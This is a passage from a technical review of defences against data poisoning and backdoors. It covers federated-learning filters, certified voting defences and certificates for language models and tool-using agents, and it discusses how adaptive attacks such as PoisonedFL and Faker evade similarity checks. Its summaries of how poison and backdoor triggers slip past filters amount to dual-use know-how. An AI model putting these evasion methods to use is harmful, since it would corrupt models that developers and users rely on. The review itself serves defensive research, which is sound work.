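A more informative experiment gave RepGuard the attacker's exact trigger. The server added the trigger to its root examples and lowered the score of any model that then changed its answer. This cut the backdoor's success rate from 49% to 12% with no loss of accuracy. The result supports the explanation above, because the defence improved once the root examples tested the behaviour the attacker wanted to change, although defenders seldom know the trigger in practice.

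*Federated Art Chase* (Perifanis and Pavlidis, 2026) found FLTrust more effective. Ten participants fine-tuned the last layer of a pretrained network that recognizes simple sketches, and the server had 1,000 root images. The malicious participants poisoned only their training data and otherwise followed the training protocol, so this test is closer to ordinary data poisoning.

| Attack | Malicious participants | Attack success, plain averaging | Attack success, FLTrust |
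|---|---|---|---|
| Circles labelled as donuts | 3 of 10 | 12.6% | 0.8% |
| Backdoor | 3 of 10 | 21.9% | 1.8% |
| Backdoor | 5 of 10 | 31.3% | 4.0% |
| Backdoor | 10 of 10 | 54.7% | 50.2% |

As the geometry predicts, FLTrust worked well against the false labels because the root set contained 100 correctly labelled circles. But it also worked well against the backdoor, which the root set did not cover.

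FLTrust reduced malicious participants' influence without excluding them. Their average trust scores were between 0.16 and 0.29, compared with 0.38 to 0.43 for honest participants, and none ever received a score of zero. In the backdoor attack by five participants, their share of the total weight fell from 50% to 27%, which helps explain why the attack succeeded less often. The success rate fell much further than their share of the weight, and Perifanis and Pavlidis attribute part of the difference to the rescaling of updates.

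The malicious scores stayed positive because 80% of each malicious participant's data in the backdoor attack was clean, so most of the update agreed with the server's. The same update also carried the poisoned part, making it an untuned version of the blend of r and a. The backdoor was still growing when training stopped, from 3.0% to 4.0% over the last ten of 50 rounds with five malicious participants. FLTrust had slowed it considerably, but it might have grown further if training had run longer or the attacker had adjusted the mixture.

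Neither study tested that attacker. Tusar and Sazid tested one that tried to keep its model's features normal on clean data, and it did no better than the standard attack against either defence. But it was designed to evade RepGuard's comparison of features, not the cosine similarity that FLTrust uses.

### Sabotage that does not oppose the reference

The adaptive attack by Cao and colleagues tried to do as much damage as possible in each round separately. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, found a weakness in that approach. The best direction for a single round keeps changing, so the attacker's pushes partly cancel out over a long training run. (Fang and Gong were also among the designers of FLTrust.)

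In their attack, PoisonedFL, the attacker instead chooses at random, once at the start, whether to push each parameter up or down in every later round. The attacker estimates the typical size of honest updates from the shared model's recent movement, so that the malicious updates look plausible. If the model stops moving in the chosen direction, the attacker infers that the server is filtering out these updates and makes them smaller. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the defence or anyone else's data.

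With one fake participant for every five genuine ones, PoisonedFL raised FLTrust's error from 3.4% to 88.7% on handwritten digits and from 34.8% to 88.8% on CIFAR-10. Random guessing gives 90% error on both. The best of seven earlier attacks reached 12.6% on the digits and 46.5% on CIFAR-10, even though five of the seven had access to every genuine participant's updates.

In a model with many parameters, a random direction starts out nearly perpendicular to the reference gradient. One small step along it barely affects the loss on the root data, but many steps in the same direction ruin the model. An attacker attempting general sabotage therefore doesn't have to oppose the reference gradient at every step. The reference gradient should point against the drift once the loss begins to rise, but in these experiments that correction was too weak to prevent the damage. FLTrust's good results against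 sabotage hold for attacks that plan one round at a time.

Other attacks target the cosine more directly. FLTrust ignores updates more than 90 degrees from the server's, and several existing attacks produce such updates, according to *Poisoning with A Pill* (2024). After the paper's method disguised these updates, their angles to the server's update were similar to those of honest updates or smaller, so FLTrust gave them at least as much weight as honest ones.

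*Can We Trust the Similarity Measurement in Federated Learning?* (Wang, Hu and Zou, 2023) presents Faker, an attack that exploits the fact that cosine similarity reduces millions of parameters to one number. Faker starts from an honestly trained model and multiplies its parameters by different positive factors, chosen to keep the similarity high while changing the parameters as much as possible. When 20 of the 100 participants were malicious and each participant held data from only half of the classes, Faker raised the error under FLTrust from 9% to 90% on digits and from 17% to 60% on clothing. When the data was evenly spread, it raised the error on digits only from 7% to 12%.

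These results may overstate the danger to FLTrust. The paper's formulas compare whole models, while FLTrust compares updates. Two models that start from the same parameters resemble each other much more than their updates do, so a malicious model can pass a similarity check more easily than a malicious update can. The paper also counts an attack as successful in any round in which FLTrust accepts all the malicious models, even if they do no harm. By that measure, two older attacks succeeded 100% of the time, but on the digit data they left the error no higher than without an attack.

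Wang, Hu and Zou propose a defence in which the server compares only a random selection of parameters, chosen after the participants have submitted their models. They report that this resists Faker. Its value against other attacks is less clear, because the cosine over a large random selection of parameters is usually close to the cosine over all of them, so an update that passes one comparison will usually pass the other. Hiding a large reference sample adds little for the same reason. A small selection is harder to predict but makes honest participants' scores noisier.

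PoisonedFL and Faker both require an attacker who can submit arbitrary parameters. Someone who only supplies text or images cannot easily move a model's parameters in a random direction, so these attacks are stronger evidence about federated learning than about filtering a dataset.

### Measuring the effect on accuracy instead

Gradients only estimate the effect of an example. A more direct method, reject on negative impact (RONI), trains a model with and without the example and compares the two on a trusted set. The defender drops the example if adding it noticeably lowers accuracy. Researchers proposed RONI for spam filters in 2008, when models were small enough to retrain many times.

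RONI avoids the approximation, but it still measures only whether an example hurts performance on the trusted set, and a targeted attack can leave accuracy there almost unchanged. Suciu and colleagues built such an attack, called StingRay, in 2018. It makes candidate poisons that resemble the target, then in effect runs the defender's test on them, estimating how much each would harm general performance and discarding those that would do too much harm.

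The method also has trouble with general sabotage. Cao and colleagues note that an earlier defence, which used a trusted set to remove suspicious updates in federated learning, was ineffective in many cases. One likely reason is that a single update or example changes accuracy very little, so its effect can be too small to distinguish from noise even when many together do serious damage.

### Selecting data by influence

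Influence functions estimate the result of retraining without actually doing it. The influence of a training example z on a test example v is

−∇L(v)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss and H is the matrix of its second derivatives. Apart from H⁻¹, which corrects for the curvature of the loss, this is the familiar dot product. (The minus sign appears because the formula gives the change in loss, so a helpful example has a negative score.)

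LESS, a method from 2024, applies a related idea to language models. A developer supplies a few examples of a task the model should do well. LESS compares the gradients of these examples with those of a large pool of instruction-tuning data, after adjusting for the training algorithm and compressing the gradients, and keeps the few percent of the pool that match best. It was designed to train a better model on less data, not to defend against attackers.

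Strict selection can concentrate poison. Suppose 0.1% of the pool is poison and the developer keeps the top-scoring 5%. If all the poison scores well enough to stay, it makes up 2% of the selected data, 20 times its original share. If the poison scores no better than average, its share stays the same. Whether selection helps or hurts the developer therefore depends on whether an attacker can raise the poison's scores.

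Two studies from 2024 show that attackers can manipulate scores of this kind, although neither attacked LESS. Both are set in a market where a developer pays data providers according to how influential their data was. In Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024), *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, the attacker changes the model used to calculate the scores, not the data. The attack moved a randomly chosen training image to the top of the ranking 64% to 88% of the time, depending on the dataset, while lowering the model's accuracy by no more than 3 percentage points. The success rate reached 94% when larger losses of accuracy were allowed.

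Like Tan and Shokri's attack on learned features, this attack works only if the attacker controls training. A developer can avoid it by computing the scores with a model from a trusted source. Yadav and colleagues also prove that some examples have scores that no choice of model can raise in this way.

In *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) studied attacks by a data provider that controls only the data it contributes. The provider makes small changes to real examples to increase its share of the payments. In one version, it trains substitute models on similar data, then adjusts its examples to maximize the dot product between the examples' gradients and those of a validation set. In tests on images and text, this raised the provider's share to between 200% and 456% of its original size. The provider needed neither the developer's model nor the actual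 validation examples.

The second version needs no substitute models. The provider queries the developer's model and changes its examples until the model predicts them badly. Such outliers tend to have large gradients and therefore large influence. This version raised the provider's share to between 185% and 643% of its original size. Methods that use cosines, including FLTrust and LESS, ignore a gradient's length, so they should be less vulnerable to this version. That doesn't protect them against the first version, which can also change the gradient's direction.

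A poisoner's example must both score high and teach the model something harmful. Wang, Deng and colleagues measured payments but did not test whether their altered examples could also carry a backdoor.

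## Can a filter come with a guarantee?

Testing a filter against known attacks cannot rule out a better attack that nobody has tried. FLTrust withstood its designers' adaptive attack, then failed against PoisonedFL. A certificate is a proved upper limit on the harm that any attack within a stated budget can do, including attacks not yet invented. Researchers have derived such limits for some filters on simple models, but the main guarantees for deep networks come from a method that doesn't filter data.

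### Bounding the worst attack on a fixed filter

Steinhardt and colleagues start with a filter whose boundary the attacker cannot move. It keeps every example that falls inside a region F, such as all points within a set distance of the true class centres. The attacker adds poison equal to a fraction ε of the clean examples, and the defender then trains a model with parameters θ. There are too many possible sets of poison to check, so the argument reduces them to a single worst point.

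It begins by replacing the loss on new data with the average loss on the clean training data, which is close to it if the model does not overfit. It then adds the loss on the poison. Losses are never negative, so any limit on the total also limits the clean part. Finally, it assumes that all the poison lies inside F and that the filter drops no clean data. The worst case is then

M = max over poison in F, min over θ, of (average clean loss + ε × average poison loss).

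In this formula the attacker moves first, and the defender responds with the best model for the mixture. Reversing the order can only help the attacker, who now sees the model before choosing the poison. Against a fixed model, the attacker can do no better than to put all the poison at the point in F that the model fits worst. M is therefore at most the smallest value, over all θ, of

U(θ) = average clean loss of θ + ε × highest loss of θ on any point in F.

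Every θ gives a valid limit on M, even if the defender would never use that model. Suppose some θ has an average clean loss of 0.03 and a loss of at most 0.2 on any point in F. With 30% poison, U = 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.09. A support vector machine has a loss of at least 1 on each example it gets wrong, so it misclassifies at most about 9% of clean examples. But if F is so large that the highest loss is 5, U is 1.53 and the limit is useless.

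The search for a low U also produces an attack, which Koh and colleagues later developed into their min-max attack. At each step, the algorithm picks the point in F that the current model fits worst and records U for that model. The lowest recorded U is the limit. For convex losses, the gap between the limit and the loss that this attack causes on the mixed data shrinks towards zero as the number of steps grows. A defender can therefore compare the two to see how much of the limit an actual attack can reach.

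Both image datasets were resilient when the filter used the true class centres. On ones and sevens, and on dogs and fish, the limit on the loss stayed below 0.1 even with 30% poison. The two text datasets were much easier to attack. On the IMDB film reviews, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%, even though the filter used the true centres. For both IMDB and the Enron emails, the limit was also far above the damage the attack achieved, so a stronger attack could do considerably more harm. Steinhardt and colleagues blame the number of features. IMDB has 89,527 different words, and most have little to do with whether a review is positive. Each such word gives the attacker more room inside F without moving the classes further apart.

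The argument depends on F staying fixed. If the defender computes the centres from the mixed data, the attacker can shift F, and putting all the poison at one point may no longer be best. For a two-class support vector machine, the best attack needs at most four distinct points. But the limit may no longer match what the attack achieves, and the algorithm isn't proven to find the worst case. With up to 5% poison, the computed limit on ones and sevens was still only 0.13. With 30%, the attack placed nearly all the poison at one spot far outside the original region. This moved the class average toward that spot and tilted the slab filter's boundary until the filter accepted the poison. On dogs and fish, a similar attack raised the error by 32 percentage points.

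Even with a fixed F, the limit covers only the average loss on ordinary inputs, so it does not rule out a single wrong prediction or a backdoor. The algorithm's guarantee also requires a convex loss, so it does not apply to deep networks.

### What a small verified set adds

A defender who doesn't know the true class centres may still have a few verified examples. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) studies how much these help when only a fraction α of the data is genuine and the rest may be anything. If half the data is genuine and the other half is a shifted copy of it, no method can tell from the data alone which half is real, but a method can narrow the possibilities to two. More generally, the paper's algorithm returns a list of roughly 1/α candidate answers, at least one of which is close to the truth, and the defender then uses the verified examples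 to choose between them. Choosing among m candidates takes a number of verified examples proportional to log m, so a handful may be enough for ten candidates.

The algorithm gives every data point its own copy of the parameters and confines all the copies to a small ellipsoid. Poison can affect the copies belonging to genuine points only by changing the ellipsoid's shape. If it changes the shape a lot, the algorithm can detect and remove it, and whatever poison remains can do only limited damage. This proves a version of the hypothesis behind filtering that concerns the poison's combined effect rather than the appearance of each example.

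For estimating an average, suppose that the genuine data has a variance of at most σ² in every direction. The best candidate then lies within a constant times

σ √(log(2/α) / α)

of the true average. With 10% genuine data, this is 5.5σ times the constant. In the earlier example with 10,000 independent features, σ is 1 and a typical clean example lies 100 from the centre. A defender using only verified examples would have to average about 330 of them to get within 5.5. The algorithm needs far fewer, but it also needs at least 100,000 untrusted examples.

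Unlike SAGE and SCR, which compare each training example with their references, this method uses the verified examples only to judge finished answers.

The guarantee is much weaker for classification. Charikar and colleagues note that for a standard linear classifier, the guarantee allows about as much extra loss as a model that ignores its input would have. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) explains that even for averages, earlier algorithms could produce only a rough list, which made the final estimate rough too. According to the same paper, the best achievable error with a few trusted points was posed as an open question.

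### Backdoors that look like ordinary features

Backdoors present a more basic problem, because their triggers can look like natural features. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, by Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, uses examples of such triggers to argue that every defence needs assumptions. In one, the attacker pastes hats onto photographs of cats and leaves the label "cat" unchanged. The photographs are plausible and correctly labelled, but adding a hat to a picture of something else pushes a model trained on them towards "cat".

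In another example, with no attacker involved, a model trained on the unmodified ImageNet photographs tends to predict "tennis ball" when someone adds a tennis ball to a picture of something else. Antlers make a CIFAR-10 model more likely to predict "deer". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that models trained on clean data have natural counterparts to most kinds of planted backdoor. A detector given only the dataset has no basis for removing the hats and keeping the antlers.

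If hats are much rarer among the verified cat photographs in a trusted reference set than among those in the training set, that is evidence of tampering. But measuring how often a rare feature occurs takes a large reference set. If 1% of genuine cat photographs contained a hat, a random sample of 30 would include none about 74% of the time. A small reference set therefore cannot distinguish a planted feature from a naturally rare one.

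Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They measure a feature's strength by how much adding one training example that contains it changes the model's output on other examples that contain it. They reason that an equally common but stronger feature would make a better backdoor than the planted one. They prove that solving a certain optimization problem identifies the poison if this assumption holds and their estimates of each example's effect are accurate enough. Solving this problem exactly is too slow, so they use an approximate search.

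They tested the method on eight backdoored versions of CIFAR-10, training 100,000 models on random subsets of each to estimate the effects. Without a defence, accuracy on images with the trigger was between 11% and 76%. Removing the highest-scoring 10% of images, or 20% in one test, raised it to at least 83% in every case. Accuracy on clean images fell by about two to three percentage points.

The assumption failed at first in one test with 5% poison. Training on half the dataset already exposed the model to so much poison that adding more no longer changed its output, and the measured strength of the trigger was close to zero. Training on 30% of the data instead solved the problem. An attacker could try to cause the same failure by adding more poison, and a defender who didn't know the amount would have to guess how large to make the subsets.

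### Letting many models vote

A defender can also leave the poison in the data and limit how much damage each example can do. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into k separate parts, trains one model on each, and combines the models' predictions by vote. A fixed rule, called a hash function, assigns each example to a part based only on the example's content, so adding or removing one example changes only one part and affects at most one vote.

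Suppose that 1,000 models vote on a photograph, with 620 votes for "dog", 300 for "cat" and 80 for other classes. In the worst case, each poisoned example switches one vote from "dog" to "cat", which narrows the gap of 320 by two. After 160 changes, the classes are tied at 460 votes each. The answer is therefore certified against 160 added or removed examples if ties go to "dog", or 159 if they go to "cat". Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because the altered version may be assigned to a different part of the training data.

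This guarantee holds whatever the poison looks like, even if the attacker knows the data, the hash function and the training procedure. The poison does not have to pass a similarity score. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger would fail on a model trained without poison. It does not cover natural triggers such as the tennis ball.

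The drawback is that each model sees only a small part of the data. In Levine and Feizi's results, the certified number is the largest number of changes at which at least half of the test images are still both correctly classified and certified:

| Dataset (training examples) | Models | Certified changes | Accuracy of the vote | Average accuracy of one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (60,000) | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% | 77.0% |
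| Handwritten digits (60,000) | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% | 49.5% |
| Traffic signs (39,209) | 50 | 20 | 89.2% | 73.9% |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000) | 50 | 9 | 70.2% | 56.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000) | 250 | 5 | 55.7% | 35.2% |

With k models, no certificate can exceed k/2. More models raise this limit but leave each model with less data, which had the larger effect on CIFAR-10. The best result there protects against poison equal to 0.018% of the dataset, while the gradient-matching attacks described earlier typically altered 1%. The accuracy of 70% is also far below the 95% or so that undefended models reached in the gradient-matching tests. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets larger certificates by using each example in several models.

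Certificates are much larger if the attacker can change only labels. The models can then learn their features from all the images, and the data needs to be split into separate parts only when they learn from the labels. On CIFAR-10, this raised the certificate to 392 changed labels, with an accuracy of 89%. The guarantee doesn't cover clean-label poison, which changes the images and leaves the labels alone.

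Khaddaj and colleagues point out that voting works well only under its own hidden assumption, that the features a model needs appear in more examples than the attacker can poison. In real datasets, many useful features appear in only a few examples. Splitting the data leaves most of the models without those features, so voting filters out the features much as it filters out poison.

### How much poison can any method tolerate?

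*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes that this trade-off is unavoidable. If the most efficient learning method needs n clean examples to classify a given input reliably, the conjecture is that no defence using a training set of N examples can tolerate more than N/n poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. If n is 500 and N is 50,000, the limit is on the order of 100.

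The intuition is that a learner needs n examples to understand the task, and if N/n of the N examples are poisoned, a random draw of n contains one poisoned example on average. A second argument applies directly to filters. Suppose two possible versions of the world have different right answers but produce similar data. An attacker can then alter a small share of the examples from one version so that the dataset looks exactly like honest data from the other. No filter can find that poison, because nothing in the dataset distinguishes it from genuine examples.

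Wang and colleagues proved the rule for three simplified tasks. The first is pure memorization, in which no example carries information about any other. In the second, the learner already knows which examples belong together and only has to match each group to its label. In the third, each class is a round Gaussian cloud. For realistic tasks, the rule is still a conjecture. Suya and colleagues argue that it overestimates how well attacks on overall accuracy work, because changing different predictions may require different poison, so a budget large enough to change any one prediction may not be enough to change all of them at once.

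If the conjecture is true, voting is close to the best possible defence. The defender can split N examples into N/n parts of n examples each, just enough to train a reliable model, and the attacker then has to corrupt a fixed share of those models. To improve the certificate, the defender has to reduce n. Wang and colleagues did this by training on more varied random alterations of each image. On CIFAR-10, models then needed only half as much data for the same accuracy, so the defender could train twice as many. The certificates roughly doubled there and more than tripled on traffic signs.

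### Certificates for language models

*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) reports that voting is still the most popular way to get a guarantee. Its framework instead trains on random samples of the data and adds random noise to the examples. The guarantee can use limits on both how many examples the attacker alters and how much each one changes. Other methods certify a single model without a vote. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) bounds the parameters that training could reach under any permitted attack. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) replaces such bounds with an exact calculation, so its method certifies every model that is robust.

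Most of this work concerns classifiers, which choose one answer from a short list. A language model writes one token, or word fragment, after another, so changing an early token can change everything that follows. Many changes to the output are also harmless. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) therefore distinguishes stability, where poison cannot change the output, from validity, where poison cannot produce a particular harmful output.

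Suppose 20 models vote on which tool an agent should use. Twelve choose to check a balance, seven to send a message and one to transfer money. An attacker needs to change only three votes to make the message win, 10 to 9, but seven to make the transfer win. With six changes, the transfer can only tie at seven votes, because the other two options still share 13. The certificate against the dangerous action is therefore larger than the certificate against any change in the outcome.

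In their largest test, Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 examples of tool use into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a one-billion-parameter model on each. For the median prompt, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the ensemble call a different tool. That is almost the maximum possible with 500 models. The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. The certificate only limits the effect of poison, so it can also apply to a wrong choice.

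Running the 500 models one after another on one GPU took 150 seconds per response, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model. Running them in parallel would restore the speed but require far more hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made the ensemble about six times faster but lowered the median certificate to 163 examples and accuracy to 54%.

The guarantees were much smaller for preference tuning, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. With 20 models per ensemble, plain voting certified, on average, about the first six tokens of a response against one changed example and less than one token against nine. Guarantees against a specific harmful response covered more tokens, 20 to 25 against one changed example and eight or nine tokens against nine changed examples.

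In practice, voting may protect a model against much more poisoning than its certificate covers. When Ghitu and Wicker used an existing attack to poison 10% of the preference data, the attack succeeded up to 49% of the time against a single model and less than 6% of the time against the ensemble. However, the attack was not designed to defeat a vote.

Labiad, Videau and colleagues (2025), in *Tuning without Peeking*, limit the influence of the data in another way. Their method, BBoxER, tries random changes to a finished model. It compares versions of the model on the whole dataset and records only which one did better. The final model depends on the data only through those results, so poison has no effect unless it tips a comparison. If each comparison is a majority vote of s independent preferences and the attacker controls m of them, the chance that b comparisons lead to a different final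 model is at most

b(2m + 1) / √(2πs).

With 100 comparisons and a million preferences, the limit is 12% for one corrupted preference and 84% for ten. Lowering it to 10% for 250 corrupted preferences would take about 40 billion preferences. Labiad and colleagues improved the mathematical reasoning of models with up to eight billion parameters in a few hundred evaluations, but they say such methods are unsuitable for training a whole model.

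Both guarantees apply only to data used after pretraining. Ghitu and Wicker's 500 models all start from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor already in that model could affect every vote. To certify pretraining by a vote against the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues found sufficient for a backdoor, a developer would need at least 500 separately pretrained models in nearly complete agreement. Souly and colleagues trained their largest model, which has 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens. Dividing those tokens among 500 models would give each one 520 million, enough to train a model with about 26 million parameters at the same ratio of data to size.

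## What is a fair test of a filter against an adaptive attacker?

Most filters have no certificate, so the evidence for them comes from failed attacks. But an attack can fail because the filter is strong or only because the attack was weak. Researchers faced this problem earlier with adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker alters slightly so that a trained model misclassifies them. The attacker doesn't change the training data there, but most of the standards for testing a defence also apply to poisoning.

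### The standard for altered test inputs

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker builds after the designer has completely specified the defence. If the designer then changes the defence, the attacker gets to adapt again. The final attack therefore serves as test data. A designer who keeps adjusting a defence until one attack fails learns little about how well it will withstand the next.

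*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) sets out what a sound test requires. The designer has to state the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, since otherwise no experiment could disprove the claim that the defence works. The attacker should know how the defence works. The defender may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and nobody can work it out by querying the system. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence, and call surviving such an attacker a bare minimum.

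Carlini and colleagues also recommend checks for a broken attack. An attack should succeed more often when it is allowed larger changes, and always when it is allowed very large ones. An attack tailored to the defence should beat every standard attack. If the results break one of these rules, the attack probably has a fault, and its failure is weak evidence that the defence works. A designer whose defence rejects suspicious inputs should also report how many clean inputs it rejects at each threshold. Carlini and colleagues warn against treating their list as a pass mark, because a useless defence could satisfy every item on it.

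### Faults in designers' own tests

The advice had some effect. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost no designers tested adaptive attacks in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues still got past all 13 defences they examined from leading conferences, using only well-known techniques. Nearly all the designers of those defences had tried adaptive attacks, but many had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without rethinking it for the new one.

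Some of the 13 defenses were detectors, which resemble filters because they accept or reject each input. One adds random noise to an image and rejects it if the model's class scores change too much. Its designers reported that it caught 71% of altered images. Standard attacks leave an image either barely across the boundary between classes or far past it, where the model's confidence is extreme, and the detector could detect both kinds. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked an ordinary image from another class and altered the input until its scores matched that image's. The detector caught 17% of these altered images, and none once the attack accounted for the noise. Feature collision works in much the same way, and a similarity filter is an obvious target for it, since the attacker only has to match something the filter accepts.

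Another defence uses a separate detector for each class. Its designers tested it with an attack that tried to raise the scores of all the wrong classes' detectors at once. The attack needed to fool only the detector for the class the model would predict, so it could improve its objective without getting any closer to success. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted one wrong class's detector at a time and kept the best result. Accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 11%, although they had thought the designers did everything right and had expected the defence to hold.

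In a third case, the designers' attack objective had four competing terms, and their code left out a standard step of the attack algorithm. A simple search between the original image and a strongly altered one reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to zero with no detections.

Attacks can also fail because the defence hides the information they need. One of the 13 defences made the model's output change erratically under tiny changes to the input, so the gradient at any one point was useless. Tramèr and colleagues averaged gradients over many nearby points and cut accuracy from the reported 50% to 0.16%. A filter that keeps or drops each example creates a similar difficulty, because a small change to the example usually doesn't change the decision. An attacker can avoid this problem by optimizing against the underlying score.

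Tramèr and colleagues add that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it, so a list of defeated attacks is little evidence that a defence is strong. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found the same pattern in language models, where defences failed against stronger adaptive attacks.

Poisoning researchers have been slower to adopt these standards. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025. Designers almost never tested their defences against an attacker who knew the defence, and rarely against clean-label attacks. They tested more than 73% of the defences on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10, while about 20% of the papers used the full ImageNet. Defences that act before training, as most filters do, made up less than 5% of the total. When Abad and colleagues tested a selection of defences on harder data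 and against stealthier attacks, the defences did substantially worse than originally reported.

### Who moves last?

An attacker who alters a test input can study the finished model first, but a poisoner has to choose the poisoned data before training, often without seeing the model, and the defender can respond afterwards.

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, studied this order of moves in a case where many people would side with the poisoner. Fawkes and LowKey are tools that people use to slightly alter their photographs before posting them, so that a face-recognition system trained on the altered photographs will fail to recognize those people in unaltered ones. The tools worked on the first system tested, which had an error rate of 55% to 77% for people who had altered their photographs and 8% for everyone else.

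But once a company has copied a photograph, its owner can no longer change how it was altered. The company can run the public tool on other faces and train its system to ignore the alterations. After Radiya-Dixit and colleagues did this, the error rate for protected users was no higher than the average. They also trained a detector, which a company could use as a filter, that found altered photographs with 99.8% precision and recall.

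A company can also wait for better methods. An updated version of Fawkes caused 100% error on the model it targeted but failed against two systems based on newer techniques. Switching to the update did not protect people who had used the old version. When half of a person's photographs carried the old alteration and half the new one, the targeted model's error rate was only 6%. The company can keep using the pictures it can already handle and ignore the rest, so the poison has to defeat every future method as well as the current ones.

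The same reasoning applies to filtering archived web data, since poison written to pass a 2021 filter may not pass a 2026 one. But the defender's advantage is smaller there for several reasons. The face-recognition company had the attack tool and could make as many examples as it liked. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues suggest that secret randomness for each user might prevent that, but nobody had built such an attack. The company could also measure its errors on faces and tell whether a fix had worked, but a backdoor leaves ordinary accuracy intact, so a defender may have no sign that an old dataset needs filtering again. Faces change slowly, while a language model needs recent text, which its developer cannot set aside for years. A model trained before the better filter arrives also keeps whatever it learned from the poisoned data.

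Some poison may also get past filters no matter how much they improve. Draganov and colleagues found that their text poison survived every data-level defence they tried. They recommend also examining the model's internals and auditing it after training.

### Why results change with the setup

Testing an altered image takes a fraction of a second, but testing a set of poisoned examples means training a model, so researchers run few trials. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum et al., 2021) reports that the original tests of three well-known attacks used 10, 30 and 50 trials per experiment, often with a fixed pair of classes. Tests this small can easily miss an attack that succeeds only occasionally. If an attack works 14% of the time, a 20-trial experiment still has about a 5% chance of recording no successes. With 100 trials, the chance is about 5% for an attack that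 works 3% of the time.

Schwarzschild and colleagues reproduced four attacks in roughly their original settings, where they succeeded 69% to 92% of the time, then changed one thing at a time. Randomly flipping and cropping the training images, which is standard practice, cut the success rate of feature collision from 92% to 51% and that of the convex polytope attack from 88% to 19%. Flipping the target image cut feature collision's success rate to 7%. The hidden trigger backdoor attack fell from 69% to 18% against a more common type of network. The researchers also found that some "clean-label" images were so distorted that a person could no longer recognize them.

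They then built a benchmark with the same rules for every attack. It limits changes to each pixel to about 3% of the full range, picks targets at random and runs 100 trials per test, except for 25 when training from scratch on Tiny ImageNet. The table shows attack success rates:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, last layer only, network known to attacker | CIFAR-10, last layer only, network unknown | CIFAR-10, from scratch | Tiny ImageNet, from scratch |
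|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% | 4% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Bullseye polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% | 44% |
| Gradient matching | – | – | 26% | 32% |
| Hidden trigger backdoor | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% | 0% |

Gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time in its designers' main test, which altered 1% of CIFAR-10, as the benchmark does. The benchmark allows half as much change per pixel and averages results over three types of network. The bullseye attack's success rate rises from 2.3% to 44% between the last two columns, although the attacker alters a smaller share of the data in Tiny ImageNet.

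A filter would look perfect if it were tested against attacks that rarely work anyway. Even with no attacker, a model that is right 95% of the time puts a random image into a particular wrong class about 0.6% of the time. Several of the from-scratch attacks on CIFAR-10 succeed at close to that rate, so they leave a filter almost nothing to stop.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also object to measuring the attacker's budget only as a percentage. When they kept the poison at 1% of the dataset and changed the dataset's size, some attacks became stronger and others weaker, and the ranking of the feature collision and convex polytope attacks changed.

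An attack's average success rate can conceal large differences between targets. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used gradient matching to try to get 100 images of planes misclassified as each of the nine other classes. They ran eight trials for each pair of image and class. The attack succeeded 79% of the time on average, but it succeeded every time for 59% of the pairs and less than 40% of the time for 17% of them. Images that models trained on clean data classify correctly throughout training tend to be harder targets, so a researcher can predict the difficulty without running an attack.

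The easiest targets matter more than the hardest when testing a filter, although Xu and colleagues conclude that tests of an attack should concentrate on the hardest. Suppose a filter lowers an attack's average success rate from 79% to 20%. It might have made every target fairly safe, or it might have protected four-fifths of them completely and the rest not at all. In the second case, an attacker who can choose among targets would pick the unprotected ones.

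### A defence tested adaptively

*What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) describes a defence that changes how the model trains and discards no data. It is not a filter, but testing it involves the same choices as testing a filter. At each step, the defender randomly splits a small batch of images into two parts. One part serves as imaginary targets, and a quick poisoning attack alters the other to try to make the model misclassify those targets. The model then trains on all the images with their correct labels, which teaches it to resist this kind of poison.

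The attacker knows the defence, the type of network and the training settings, but not the random numbers that set the model's starting point and the order of the data. Geiping and colleagues tried three ways to attack with gradient matching:

- The attacker prepares poison on an ordinary model, as usual. This fails badly because the defended model's gradients are different. Geiping and colleagues give the defence little credit for that, since most changes to training, such as a new learning rate, would have a similar effect.
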